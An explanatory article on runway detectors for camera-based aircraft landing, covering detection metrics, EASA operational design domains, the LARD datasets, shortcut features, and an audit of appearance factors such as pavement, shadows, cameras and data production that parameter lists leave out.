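# Airport appearance factors that parameter lists leave out, and shortcut features in runway detectors

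## Runway detectors, operational design domains and shortcut features

A runway detector is a computer-vision program that finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera on an approaching aircraft. It is the first part of a vision-based landing system, which works out the aircraft's position from the runway's position and shape in the image. Airliners can already land automatically using equipment such as the Instrument Landing System, a set of radio transmitters at the airport. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced an open dataset of runway images, reports that this equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and that automatic landings reduce the number of aircraft an airport can accept per hour, so crews use them only in bad weather. A camera might provide guidance without slowing traffic, and might also take over some of the workload if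 airlines one day fly with a single pilot.

Modern runway detectors are neural networks, which developers train on thousands of images with the runway marked instead of writing rules for recognising one. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the marks. This works well, but it does not reveal which properties of the images the network uses, so it is hard to state in advance where the detector will work.

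### The three-stage landing pipeline

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage landing system. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same design and credits it to the company Daedalean.

1. An object detector takes the whole camera image and returns a bounding box, meaning an upright rectangle around the runway. The system then crops the image to that box.
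2. A second model locates features of the runway inside the crop, typically its four corners.
3. The system computes the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the runway. This step is ordinary geometry: the system holds the real-world coordinates of the corners and works out from where the camera would record them at those pixels.

Errors in the first stage affect the later stages. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the second stage has too few corners to find, and Zouzou and colleagues note that pose estimates become unreliable with fewer than three. If the box is much too large, the second stage locates the corners less precisely.

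Some newer designs merge the stages. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) at Airbus trained a single network to predict the box, the corners and the runway's edge lines together, because the edges often stay in view after the near corners have left the picture. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of fast object detectors used in much of the runway research. In either design, a network has to find the runway in the full image, and the discussion below concerns that task.

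### How researchers score a detector

A detector's score has to reflect how well each box fits, how many runways the detector misses and how often it draws a box where there is no runway. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box and the true box share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This counts as a correct detection under a threshold of 0.5, but under a threshold of 0.75 it counts as a false detection and the runway counts as missed.

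That box could be one of four that the detector produces on a test set with four runways. One of the boxes is on a motorway, and one runway has no box. The evaluator ranks the boxes by the detector's confidence and goes down the list, calculating precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all runways found so far) after each one.

| Box, most confident first | IoU | Precision and recall at threshold 0.5 | Precision and recall at threshold 0.75 |
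|---|---|---|---|
| Close fit | 0.90 | 1.00, 0.25 | 1.00, 0.25 |
| Shifted box | 0.67 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Motorway | 0 | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.25 |
| Close fit | 0.85 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| **Average precision** | | **0.69** | **0.38** |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, after smoothing that gives each recall level the best precision found at that level or any higher one. The stricter threshold nearly halves the score, even though the detector's output is the same in both columns. Papers usually report mAP, the mean of AP over all object classes, which equals AP for a detector whose only class is "runway". mAP@50 means a threshold of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 means an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

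One detector in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) scores 0.967 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.812 at 0.75 and 0.697 on plain mAP, which normally means the average over thresholds. Comparing two published scores therefore requires checking their thresholds first.

A detector can score well and still have faults that matter for landing. The shifted box in the example passes at 0.5 but leaves out a fifth of the runway's box, quite possibly including a corner. Zouzou and colleagues therefore require the predicted box to contain the whole true box as well. AP is also an average over the test set. The test half of the LARD 2.0 data covers roughly 130 airports, so a detector that missed every runway at one typical airport would lose less than one percentage point of recall, and a failure confined to one unusual kind of airport would barely affect the score.

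### The operational design domain

A test score describes performance on the test images. To say where the detector may be used, developers write an operational design domain (ODD). Cappi and colleagues trace the term to a car-industry standard on driving automation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adapted it in its concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines the ODD as the conditions in which an AI/ML constituent, the part of the system that contains the learned model, is "specifically designed to function as intended". EASA uses a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions of the whole system, because a description at that level is too coarse to guide the choice of training images.

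EASA describes an ODD as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. In LARD 2.0, for instance, the permitted range of roll angles narrows as the aircraft gets closer to the runway. A *declared parameter* is a condition that the ODD names, with a permitted range or set of values. Typical examples are distance to the runway and the presence of threshold markings, the painted stripes at the start of a runway that some papers call the "piano". An *undeclared factor* is anything else that changes the image. Depending on which parameters the ODD lists, this could include the colour of the surrounding fields, the length of the shadows or the make of the camera.

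Cappi and colleagues also require each parameter to come from a recognised nomenclature, to be understandable to people, and to be either a number or an item from a fixed set of values. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA offers no further guidance on how to define an ODD, and proposes a tabular format for it.

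A good deal rests on the list all the same. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Much of that evidence comes from data, and two properties link a dataset to an ODD:

- *Completeness* is the extent to which the dataset covers the ODD by stated criteria.
- *Representativeness* is the match between the dataset's distribution over the declared parameters and the distribution that the developer specified.

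If distance is the only parameter and its specified distribution is even from 6 kilometres down to 300 metres, a dataset with images at every distance in that range is complete. But it is not representative if nine-tenths of the images come from the last kilometre.

The definition of representativeness given here follows the draft industry standard ED-324, as quoted by Cappi and colleagues. EASA's wording is broader and compares the data with the actual inputs the system will meet. A developer can check the draft standard's version by counting images for each parameter, but the count covers only the listed parameters. EASA's version would in principle also cover undeclared factors, but it gives no way to count factors that nobody has named. Neither text is settled law, and EASA has since put more detailed specifications out for comment.

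### The LARD dataset

Much of the public research on this subject uses one dataset, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus, the engineering firm Scalian, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry released it in 2023. The training set holds 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports, all generated with Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views from satellite imagery. The test set has 2,221 generated images from 40 further airports and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. Generated images take little work to label because, once someone has recorded the coordinates of a runway's corners, software can project them into any number of views.

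Version 2 appeared in 2026, from a team that also included Thales and the French defence procurement agency. It has about 110,000 generated images of 260 airports, many of which have several runways. The images come from three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Bougacha and colleagues kept about half of the airports for testing. No images of these *held-out airports* went into training.

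Companies tend to keep larger collections of real images private. Fritsch and colleagues, for example, trained an Airbus network on 6,730 proprietary images from real approaches to 95 airports. Outsiders must therefore rely mostly on generated images to check runway detectors.

### Shortcut features

Suppose a network has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In its training photographs, most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land. The network can classify nearly all of these photographs correctly from the background alone, but if it does, it will misclassify a landbird at the edge of a lake.

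*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from the Technical University of Darmstadt, uses this case to distinguish spurious correlations from shortcuts, which people often confuse. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link, such as the one between water and waterbirds, between the right answer and a feature that is irrelevant to the task as its designers intended it. A *shortcut* exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

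Correlation and reliance call for different evidence, because a correlation is a property of the data, which anyone with the images can look for by counting, while reliance is a property of one trained network. A dataset may be full of waterbirds on water while the network uses the shape of the bill. The survey accepts that this is possible in principle, but reports that models often do rely on the shortcut. If every runway in a training set lies among green fields, there is reason to suspect that the detector relies on the fields, but this does not prove that it does. An ordinary test score may not show whether it does, because if the test images have the same green fields, a detector that depends on them can score as well as one that ignores them.

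Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. The survey notes that for classifying habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. For runways, Cappi and colleagues include the four-sided shape, the clear edge against the surroundings and the main markings among the defining features. They think the colour of the surrounding land and nearby buildings, mountains and water should have no effect on detection. Some features, such as dark tyre marks, fall in between. Tyre marks are a useful cue, and people may use them without noticing, but not every runway has heavy ones, so Cappi and colleagues want a detector that also works without them.

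A *shortcut feature* of a runway detector is an image feature that the detector relies on and that predicts the right answer in the training data, but that is not part of what makes something a runway.

### Parameters and pixels

A parameter list describes an airport and an approach in a few terms that people chose because they understand them. The detector's input is an array of pixels, about three million numbers for a colour image of the size used in LARD 2.0. Images with the same parameters can easily have different pixels. A scenario file in LARD 2.0, for example, fixes the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and the date and time. Five image sources each produce a picture from that file, with different ground textures, lighting and buildings. The five pictures are practically the same case in position, attitude and time, but the detector may treat them differently,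 depending on which features it relies on.

Two airports can match on every parameter declared in the operational design domain (ODD) and still differ in a way that changes the detector's output. A dataset can also be complete and representative over those parameters while every airport in it shares a feature that airports elsewhere lack. EASA's glossary covers part of this problem with the term *novelty*, which means data that falls inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if a missing parameter were included. People can only apply this definition once they have identified the missing parameter.

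The alternative is to approve the detector for named airports one at a time. This avoids having to describe airports in general, but it doesn't permit landings at unlisted airports.

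## Auditing a list of airport parameters for missing appearance factors

To audit a list of parameters, one asks, for each entry, what can still change in the image under that entry. The ODD of the LARD dataset is a good example because Cappi and colleagues explain where each of its conditions came from, and Bougacha and colleagues later revised the ODD for LARD 2.0.

### The LARD parameters

The list begins with six parameters that describe the geometry of a landing. Three give the aircraft's position, as a distance along the runway's centreline and two angles for how far to the side and how high it is. The other three give its attitude: yaw (nose left or right), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (one wing lower than the other). Each parameter has a range, and Cappi and colleagues call the set of all positions and attitudes within the six ranges the generic landing approach cone. Bougacha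 and colleagues changed every range for LARD 2.0.

| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 to 0.08 nautical miles (about 5,560 to 150 m) before the aiming point | 6,000 to 280 m before the threshold |
| Angle to the side | ±4° | ±3° |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24° beyond 2,500 m, ±18.5° closer in |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
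| Roll | ±10° | ±30° beyond 4,500 m, ±15° down to 2,500 m, ±10° closer in |

The threshold is the start of the part of the runway used for landing, and the aiming point is a painted target 300 metres beyond it. Cappi and colleagues then add four conditions that are not geometric:

1. The runway has threshold markings.
2. The aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway, although others may be visible.
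3. The whole runway is visible, with nothing in front of it.
4. The landing takes place in clear daylight, without clouds, rain or other bad weather.

Some of these conditions exist because of software limits. A detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use, so Cappi and colleagues allowed only one. Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they required clear daylight. They did not consider the daylight restriction critical and note that a later version of their image generator, which also works with Flight Simulator, removed the need for it.

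It helps to check the existing entries against each other before looking for missing ones. As written, the distance range in the first version ends about 150 metres before the aiming point, or about 150 metres past the threshold. A forward-facing camera cannot see the start of the runway from there, so the third condition cannot hold. LARD 2.0 avoids this problem because its range ends 280 metres before the threshold. The LARD 2.0 paper gives a pitch range of −15° to +5°, but Bougacha and colleagues give −5° to 15° in slides for a 2025 conference, so anyone who reuses the range has to find out which direction counts as positive.

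The data also need checking against the list. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared 12,212 LARD training images with the approach cone and found that only 7,868 (64%) were inside it. The sampling method may explain this, because Ducoffe and colleagues generated positions and attitudes by adding unbounded Gaussian noise to the middle of each range. If each of the six parameters independently left its range 7% of the time, about 35% of the images would break at least one limit. Cappi and colleagues had checked that the training positions span the whole cone, but this does not rule out positions outside it. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues drew values evenly from within the limits. They also labelled runways that fall slightly outside as "Extended ODD", since small differences between image sources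 can push a borderline case over the limit.

LARD 2.0 also covers different airports. Bougacha and colleagues started from the world's 300 busiest and kept 260. They allowed several runways per image because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. They still required threshold markings, which excludes smaller runways with other markings at the same airports. They also still required good weather, because some of their image sources can only show good weather.

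Neither version has a parameter for the appearance of the pavement, the surrounding land or the shadows. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that a list of operating conditions "could be infinite depending on the level of details", and suggest limiting it to situations a human could handle.

### Ranking visual concepts

Cappi and colleagues do discuss appearance, but in a separate ranking of what they call concepts, meaning things that a person might recognise in the image. There are four ranks:

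- *Primary* concepts are the defining features, such as the runway's shape, edge and main markings. If one is missing, the object is not a runway.
- *Secondary* concepts support the decision, but a runway may lack them. Examples are the control tower, parallel taxiways, parked aircraft and dark tyre marks.
- *Tertiary* concepts, such as nearby buildings and the seasonal colour of the land, should make no difference.
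- *Quaternary* concepts rule out a runway. Cars, a central divider and traffic signs, for example, show that the object is a motorway. Developers can build this part of the ranking from a detector's false detections.

The ranks depend on distance. In the example scenario for LARD 2.0, the image is 1,024 pixels wide and the camera's field of view is 60°. At 6 kilometres, a runway 45 metres wide is about seven pixels across, too few to separate the stripes at the threshold. Cappi and colleagues point out that, at long range, a motorway may have all the primary features of a runway that are still visible. Requiring threshold markings therefore limits the choice of airports but has little effect on what the detector sees in the most distant images.

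The ranks also overlap. The edge of the runway is a primary concept and the colour of the surrounding land is tertiary, but how clear the edge is depends on the colour contrast between the runway and the land. In pale sand, pale concrete has a weaker edge than dark asphalt. A detector that used only primary concepts might therefore still perform worse when the land changed colour, and a rule that land colour should not affect performance would be hard to meet in full.

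The ranking records what experts think a detector should use, which may differ from what a trained network uses. Cappi and colleagues suggest using explainability methods, which estimate what in an image led to a detection, and then looking up the rank of each concept identified. They would treat a detector's reliance on a tertiary concept as a bias and remove it by changing the training data or retraining.

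The tertiary rank is still useful at the start of an audit, because experts who write a parameter list are likely to leave out whatever they consider irrelevant.

### Finding undeclared factors systematically

An auditor who looks for missing factors without a method will probably find only the familiar ones. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, at the Austrian Institute of Technology, offer a procedure called CV-HAZOP, which adapts a risk assessment method to computer vision. It divides the scene and the system into five "locations": the light sources, the medium the light travels through, the objects, the observer (here the camera) and the algorithm. The auditor lists the parameters of each location, such as an object's texture, position and reflectance. The auditor then combines each one with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", and works out what each combination could mean and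 what might go wrong. For the reflectance of threshold stripes, for example, "less" might suggest worn paint and "more" might suggest glare from a wet surface.

The original paper, *CV-HAZOP*, used the resulting checklist to measure how many hazards three stereo vision test datasets covered. A later paper from the same institute, on test data for dependable computer vision applications, reports that the checklist has over 1,000 entries. The entries are written for any vision system, so someone who knows airports still has to translate them. The factors below are grouped under five headings: pavement and paint, surroundings, light and shadow, the camera, and traces of data production. The last is included because runway datasets consist mostly of generated images.

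### Pavement and paint

The LARD ODD includes threshold markings only as present or absent, which covers many different appearances. In the United States, the FAA's *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020) are voluntary for some airports and mandatory for certain funded projects. They let airports postpone some changes until the next repainting, so older and newer designs can coexist. An earlier FAA edition sets the number of threshold stripes by runway width, and the edition after it requires black borders around markings on light-coloured pavement. In Norway, a pilot briefing from the airport operator Avinor (2024) shows several layouts for displaced thresholds, which are set back from the start of the pavement. The pavement in front has white or double yellow edge lines, depending on the airport.

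Snow can also hide paint that is present. A Norwegian airport chart from Avinor (2025) warns that snow may hide a painted boundary in winter. The boundary is not a runway marking, but snow can cover runway paint too. Avinor's *AIP SUP 44/2026* (2026) lists twelve airports, including Tromsø and Svalbard, with permanent permission to use "Specially Prepared Winter Runways", where aircraft land on treated snow or ice. On a sunny day, such a runway meets the LARD weather condition, which concerns the air and not the ground. If it has threshold markings under the snow, it arguably meets the markings condition too. Images of it would become novelty data once someone proposed a parameter for snow cover.

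The ODD does not mention the pavement itself. Cappi and colleagues report that the LARD runways have different surface types, typically asphalt and concrete, but they set no range or proportion for these. The ODD also omits tyre marks.

### Surroundings

No parameter in either version describes the land around the runway. Ducoffe and colleagues want this land to vary, and say that their choice of airports brings in grass, snow, dirt, cities, water and mountains. Their evidence is a world map of the airports, and they do not report how many have each kind of surroundings.

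The number of airports matters more here than the number of images. The first LARD training set has about 450 images of each runway, but they mostly show the same landscape from different positions. With 16 training airports, some landscapes may occur at only one or two. If the only desert airport also has a long concrete runway with heavy tyre marks, the network cannot learn from the training data which of these features belong to runways in general. LARD 2.0 has about 130 training airports, which makes this problem less likely for common landscapes but may not help with rare ones.

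Roads, canals and taxiways that run alongside the runway also belong in this category. They can look like runways from a distance, and the ODD does not limit how many there are or how close they can be.

### Light and shadow

The ODD has no parameter for the height or direction of the sun, although "clear daylight" covers most of the day in good weather. A hangar 20 metres high casts a shadow about 12 metres long when the sun is 60° above the horizon, and about 113 metres long when it is at 10°. The longer shadow is more than twice the width of a typical large runway. An annotated version of the CV-HAZOP checklist includes the possibility that an algorithm will confuse a shadow with an object. A runway detector might therefore detect a false edge across the pavement.

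Recording the time of day does not fully solve the problem, because the recorded time may not match the shadows in the image. The example LARD 2.0 scenario file in the slides is set to 1 June 2020 at 10:00. A flight simulator can calculate the shadows for that moment, but a virtual globe shows satellite photographs, which already contain the shadows from when they were taken. Changing the time in the file does not move those shadows.

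Some developers already vary shadows. Fritsch and colleagues added artificial shadows to their training images, along with blur, changes of colour and contrast, and blanked-out patches. The photographs themselves also vary, since they include night approaches and different kinds of weather.

### The camera and its image processing

The system's task description assumes a camera on the aircraft's nose that faces the runway. Cappi and colleagues note that the focal length affects the runway's size and position in the image, but give no permitted range for it. The ODD does not include exposure, focus, sensor noise, lens dirt or the software that turns sensor readings into a picture.

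These factors can also affect each other. *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for the NRTK software toolkit, explains that glare can upset a camera's automatic exposure as well as hide an object. A reflection from a wet taxiway could therefore darken the whole image, including the runway. It also mentions cameras that switch to black and white in low light.

Dario and colleagues showed that a check of the declared geometry cannot detect such changes. They altered 2,212 generated test images from LARD with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, artificial fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stayed the same, so when an automatic check was run on these parameters, its result did not change. But the share of images on which the detector made at least one error rose from 20% for the originals to 24%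 with light fog, 60% with the strongest brightness change and 82% with the strongest noise.

The strongest changes are severe, so 82% is not an expected error rate in service, but even the mildest version of every change increased the errors. The fog result is also useful for an audit, because a declared condition protects the system only if something can measure it. Fog breaks the weather condition and is therefore a declared exclusion, but the LARD metadata have no weather field, so a check that relies on them will miss it.

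### Traces of data production

Google Earth Studio adds a watermark to its images. Cappi and colleagues expect users to remove it by cropping 300 pixels each from the top and bottom, which reduces the height of a LARD image from 2,648 to 2,048 pixels. If every image has the watermark, it does not help a network locate the runway. In a dataset with several image sources, however, a network could use a watermark on some of the images to identify which tool produced them, and could then use anything else that differs between the tools.

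Other traces are harder to see. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google does not disclose how it combines satellite images and adapts them to the user's settings, and that this process "may potentially induce synthetic biases". Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the X-Plane simulator, and it did poorly on images from the other four sources. The list of operating conditions understandably leaves out the image source, since it is not a condition of flight. But if a detector relies on features of its training source, differences between that source's images and those from the aircraft's camera will affect its performance.

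### Restrictions introduced by data preparation

An ODD can also become narrower without anyone editing it. Whenever developers discard images, they remove some conditions from the data, but the written ODD still includes them.

For LARD 2.0, for example, Bougacha and colleagues cut the number of airports from 300 to 260 by removing those whose satellite images were too pixelated or otherwise too poor to analyse. Satellite image quality is not a property of the airport, and an aircraft's camera would still capture these airports clearly. But if poor images are more common in some regions or climates, the dataset will contain fewer runways from those places.

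They then discarded individual images. They had planned 30 images of each of about 980 runways from each source, or roughly 29,400 per source. According to the slides, they kept 26,959 from Flight Simulator (about 92%) but only 18,125 from Bing Maps (about 62%). In some rejected images, the camera was inside a hillside. In others, the runway markings were heavily degraded or missing, which the paper describes as artefacts of the virtual globes. But a real runway with badly worn paint may look much the same. In practice, the condition "has threshold markings" has become closer to "has threshold markings that are clear in the available imagery".

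A neural network did part of the sorting. To correct the coordinates of the runway corners, the team collected about 12,000 overhead images of runway thresholds. They trained the network on some 3,400 hand-labelled examples to recognise images with a complete, visible set of markings, and it accepted 8,000. Systematic mistakes by the network could affect which runways enter the dataset. If it tended to reject unusual paint layouts, for instance, those layouts would be rare in the training data, and the ODD would not show this.

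Preparation also affects where the runway appears in the image. In the first LARD dataset, most runway centres are around the middle and few are near the top or bottom, because space was reserved for the watermark and pitch was limited. In the real landing videos, they are somewhat towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit. The ODD has no entry for the runway's position in the image, although one could calculate it from the six geometric parameters and the camera's mounting and focal length.

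An auditor should ask for the discarded images as well as the final dataset, with the reason for each exclusion. If an excluded condition can occur in service, the developers can restore it to the data or state in the ODD that it is excluded.

### A worked audit of LARD 2.0

The results of an audit fit in a table that records whether the ODD declares each factor and whether anyone can measure it. A developer cannot set a range for a factor without a measurement, which may have to come from a source other than the metadata. Dario and colleagues, for example, calculated brightness, colour saturation and the amount of edges directly from the pixels.

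The third question is whether the factor varies in the data. For many factors the answer is "uncontrolled", meaning that the factor probably differs between airports, but the developers set no target for it and published no count. The data may contain plenty of variety, but the amount is unknown. Factors that are undeclared and barely vary deserve attention first, because a test on this dataset provides almost no information about them.

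| Factor | Declared? | Measurable? | Varied in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | Yes, 6,000 to 280 m | Yes, from the scenario file | Yes, evenly within each segment of the approach |
| Presence of threshold markings | Yes | Yes, from close or overhead images | No, always present |
| Wear or snow on the markings | No | Yes, by inspection or from airport reports | Little, because filtering removes severe cases |
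| Pavement material | No | Yes, from airport records | Uncontrolled |
| Tyre marks | No | Yes, by inspecting close images | Uncontrolled |
| Colour of the surrounding land | No | Yes, from the pixels around the runway | Uncontrolled |
| Length and direction of shadows | No | Yes, from the date and time in simulators, but only from the image in virtual globes | Uncontrolled |
| Fog or haze | Yes, excluded | Partly, from the pixels | No |
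| Exposure, focus and sensor noise | No | Yes, from the pixels and camera tests | No, software rendered the images |
| Camera's field of view | No | Yes, from the camera's specification | Apparently not, 60° in the published example |
| Image source | No | Yes, known for every image | Yes, five sources in unequal numbers |

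## Deciding what a complete list would be, and whether a finite one exists

An audit adds parameters to a list, but the auditor still needs a rule for when to stop, and that rule depends on what it means for the list to be complete. Completeness here is a property of the list, not of a dataset as it has been so far.

### Notation and three meanings of "complete"

Let *p* stand for the values of the declared parameters, such as distance and roll, and *u* for those of the undeclared factors, such as land colour and exposure. The error rate *e(p, u)* is the share of images with those values on which the detector fails. The evaluator must first define failure. Dario and colleagues, for example, count an image as a failure if the detector misses the runway or draws an extra box, with an IoU threshold of 0.7.

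If *u* described everything down to the noise in each pixel, each pair (*p, u*) would give exactly one image, and the error rate would be 0 or 1. In practice, *u* is a description such as "asphalt, green fields, low sun", which many images fit, so the error rate can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A list could then be complete in any of these senses:

- **(a)** *p* fixes the image. Once the declared parameters have their values, no undeclared factor can change a pixel.
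- **(b)** *p* includes every factor to which this trained detector responds. Other factors may change the image, but not the detector's output.
- **(c)** Within each cell of *p*, the error rate varies with *u* by no more than a stated tolerance. A cell is a block of parameter values, such as all distances from 2,500 to 4,500 metres with a roll of less than 5°.

### A list that fixes the image

Cappi and colleagues at one point define the ODD of the detection task as the infinite set of all images that could occur during a landing on an extremely large set of runways. This definition leaves nothing out, but they call it unexploitable, and nobody could check a dataset against it.

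No practical list of parameters fully determines the image. Each LARD 2.0 scenario file, for example, produces five different pictures. Even the geometry differs slightly. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates can correspond to slightly different places in different tools. They also found that an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label unusable, so they had to build a separate database of runway corners for each image source.

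Inside a single simulator, a finite list can in principle specify the image, because the scenario, the scenery files and the software settings determine every pixel. No such list exists for a real camera over a real airport. ISO 34503, a car-industry standard that Cappi and colleagues cite, uses the term "target operational domain" for the real conditions that a system may meet. Cappi and colleagues describe this domain as impossible to specify. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, likewise write that ODDs necessarily remain approximations. Dario and colleagues point out that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain.

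### A list of everything the detector responds to

A list in sense (b) could be much shorter, because a detector may ignore most of the differences between images. A finite list always exists, since the detector computes its output from a finite number of pixels. But an ODD needs factors that people can understand and measure, and a short list of those may not exist.

The developer also has to set a threshold for what counts as a response, for example by ignoring shifts in the predicted box of less than one pixel. Almost any change to the image will move the box by a fraction of a pixel, so without a threshold nearly everything would be on the list.

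Some of the factors would also seem out of place in an ODD because they describe the dataset rather than the conditions at an airport. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. If desert airports tend to have pale concrete runways, that correlation exists in the world, and an ODD could include it. If the images from one virtual globe are sharper than the rest, a detector may respond to that too, but a pilot could not check for it before landing.

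The main difficulty is that the list is specific to one trained network. Dario and colleagues use the term *model scope* for the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct, and note that two models have two different scopes. This also applies to two networks with the same design and training data, because training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. A number called the random seed controls both, so changing it produces a different network.

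D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Mean accuracy on the standard test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same test images, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard scores were of little use for predicting which copies would do well on the pixelated images.

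Another of their experiments is closer to the runway case because it involves a change of camera. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point. The copies varied more on a camera type that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

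D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the training data favor a wrong feature. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they believe to be cancerous, the marks contain information that the rest of the photograph may lack. Any model with the best possible score then has to use the marks, and retraining with a new seed would not help. Runway images are probably more often ambiguous than misleading in this way. If every training runway lies among green fields, whether the trained network uses the runway's outline or the fields can depend on chance.

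More recent studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six copies of a speech recognition model had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on familiar recordings, but up to 8.57 points apart on recordings from a different collection. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that differences between seeds increase the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

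These results concern performance, and two networks could perform differently while using the same features. Two other studies compared the features more directly. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trained 100 decision-tree models to predict a car's actions from descriptions of traffic scenes. All 100 performed within 2% of each other, but the features that mattered most varied considerably between models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, compared pairs that gave the same answer for the same input, and estimated which parts of the input had contributed most to each network's answer. These estimates could differ even between networks with nearly equal accuracy, although Apicella and colleagues warn that such estimates do not prove that the networks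 work in different ways.

None of these experiments used a runway detector, so the size of the effect for runways is unknown. A developer could measure it by training ten copies of a detector with different seeds and comparing them on airports unlike those in the training set. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that a list in sense (b) still holds after retraining, even if the retraining only added images of a few more airports.

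### A list that keeps the error rate within a tolerance

For a safety argument, the detector can respond to undeclared factors as long as its error rate stays acceptable whatever those factors are. Sense (c) provides this. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of the test images in some cell, and its error rate in that cell varies with *u* by at most half a percentage point. Then no undeclared condition can have an error rate above 1.5%, and the test result remains useful even if an airline flies to a different mix of airports. Without a tolerance, the 1% applies only to the mix of conditions in the test set.

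One well-measured exception is enough to refute a claim of this kind. Dario and colleagues' tests on altered images illustrate this if their whole test set counts as a single cell. The error rate on the original images was 20%. If the tolerance were five percentage points above that, the mildest fog and defocus would be acceptable, but the mildest frosted-glass blur (27%), brightness change (28%) and noise (32%) would not.

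Supporting the claim is much harder than refuting it. If there are ten undeclared factors with only two values each, every cell contains 1,024 combinations. Testing the factors one at a time would cover only eleven of these and would miss any interactions between factors. For example, low sun on asphalt and noon sun on pale concrete may both be harmless, while low sun on pale concrete produces enough glare to hide the runway's edges. A dataset can include many images of each factor but none that combine them.

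Real images from randomly chosen airports will also include some factors that nobody has named, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. This is a good reason to use such images, but results from them apply only to the kinds of airports, seasons and cameras in the sample.

Methods for demonstrating coverage start from the declared parameters, so they do not show whether the list of parameters is complete. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), EASA's guidelines require proof that the data leave no critical gaps within the ODD. The paper proposes grouping the parameters, working out how they depend on each other and dividing their ranges into cells. If snow is not a declared parameter, a dataset could fill every cell without including any images of snow.

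Christensen and colleagues derive the ODD from recorded data instead of asking experts to set its limits. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, and a new condition belongs to the ODD if it is close enough to the anchors. This method can reveal an irregular region that experts would have missed, but someone has to choose the parameters before recording starts. In their mathematical definition, anything that is not a parameter can enter only as noise.

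### Novelty data

EASA uses the term *novelty* for data that a missing parameter would have excluded. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term, and sorts the data that a model may meet in service into categories. The paper came out of the joint working groups in which the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are drafting ED-324.

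Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the categories with a model for use during take-off. Its ODD has two parameters, altitude from 0 to 15,000 feet and Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound) from 0 to 0.4. The wider system must also handle airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but there was too little data from such airports to train the model on them.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
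|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters are at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD, sometimes because the ODD is too narrow | Mach 0.5, which a heavy cargo aircraft might reach |
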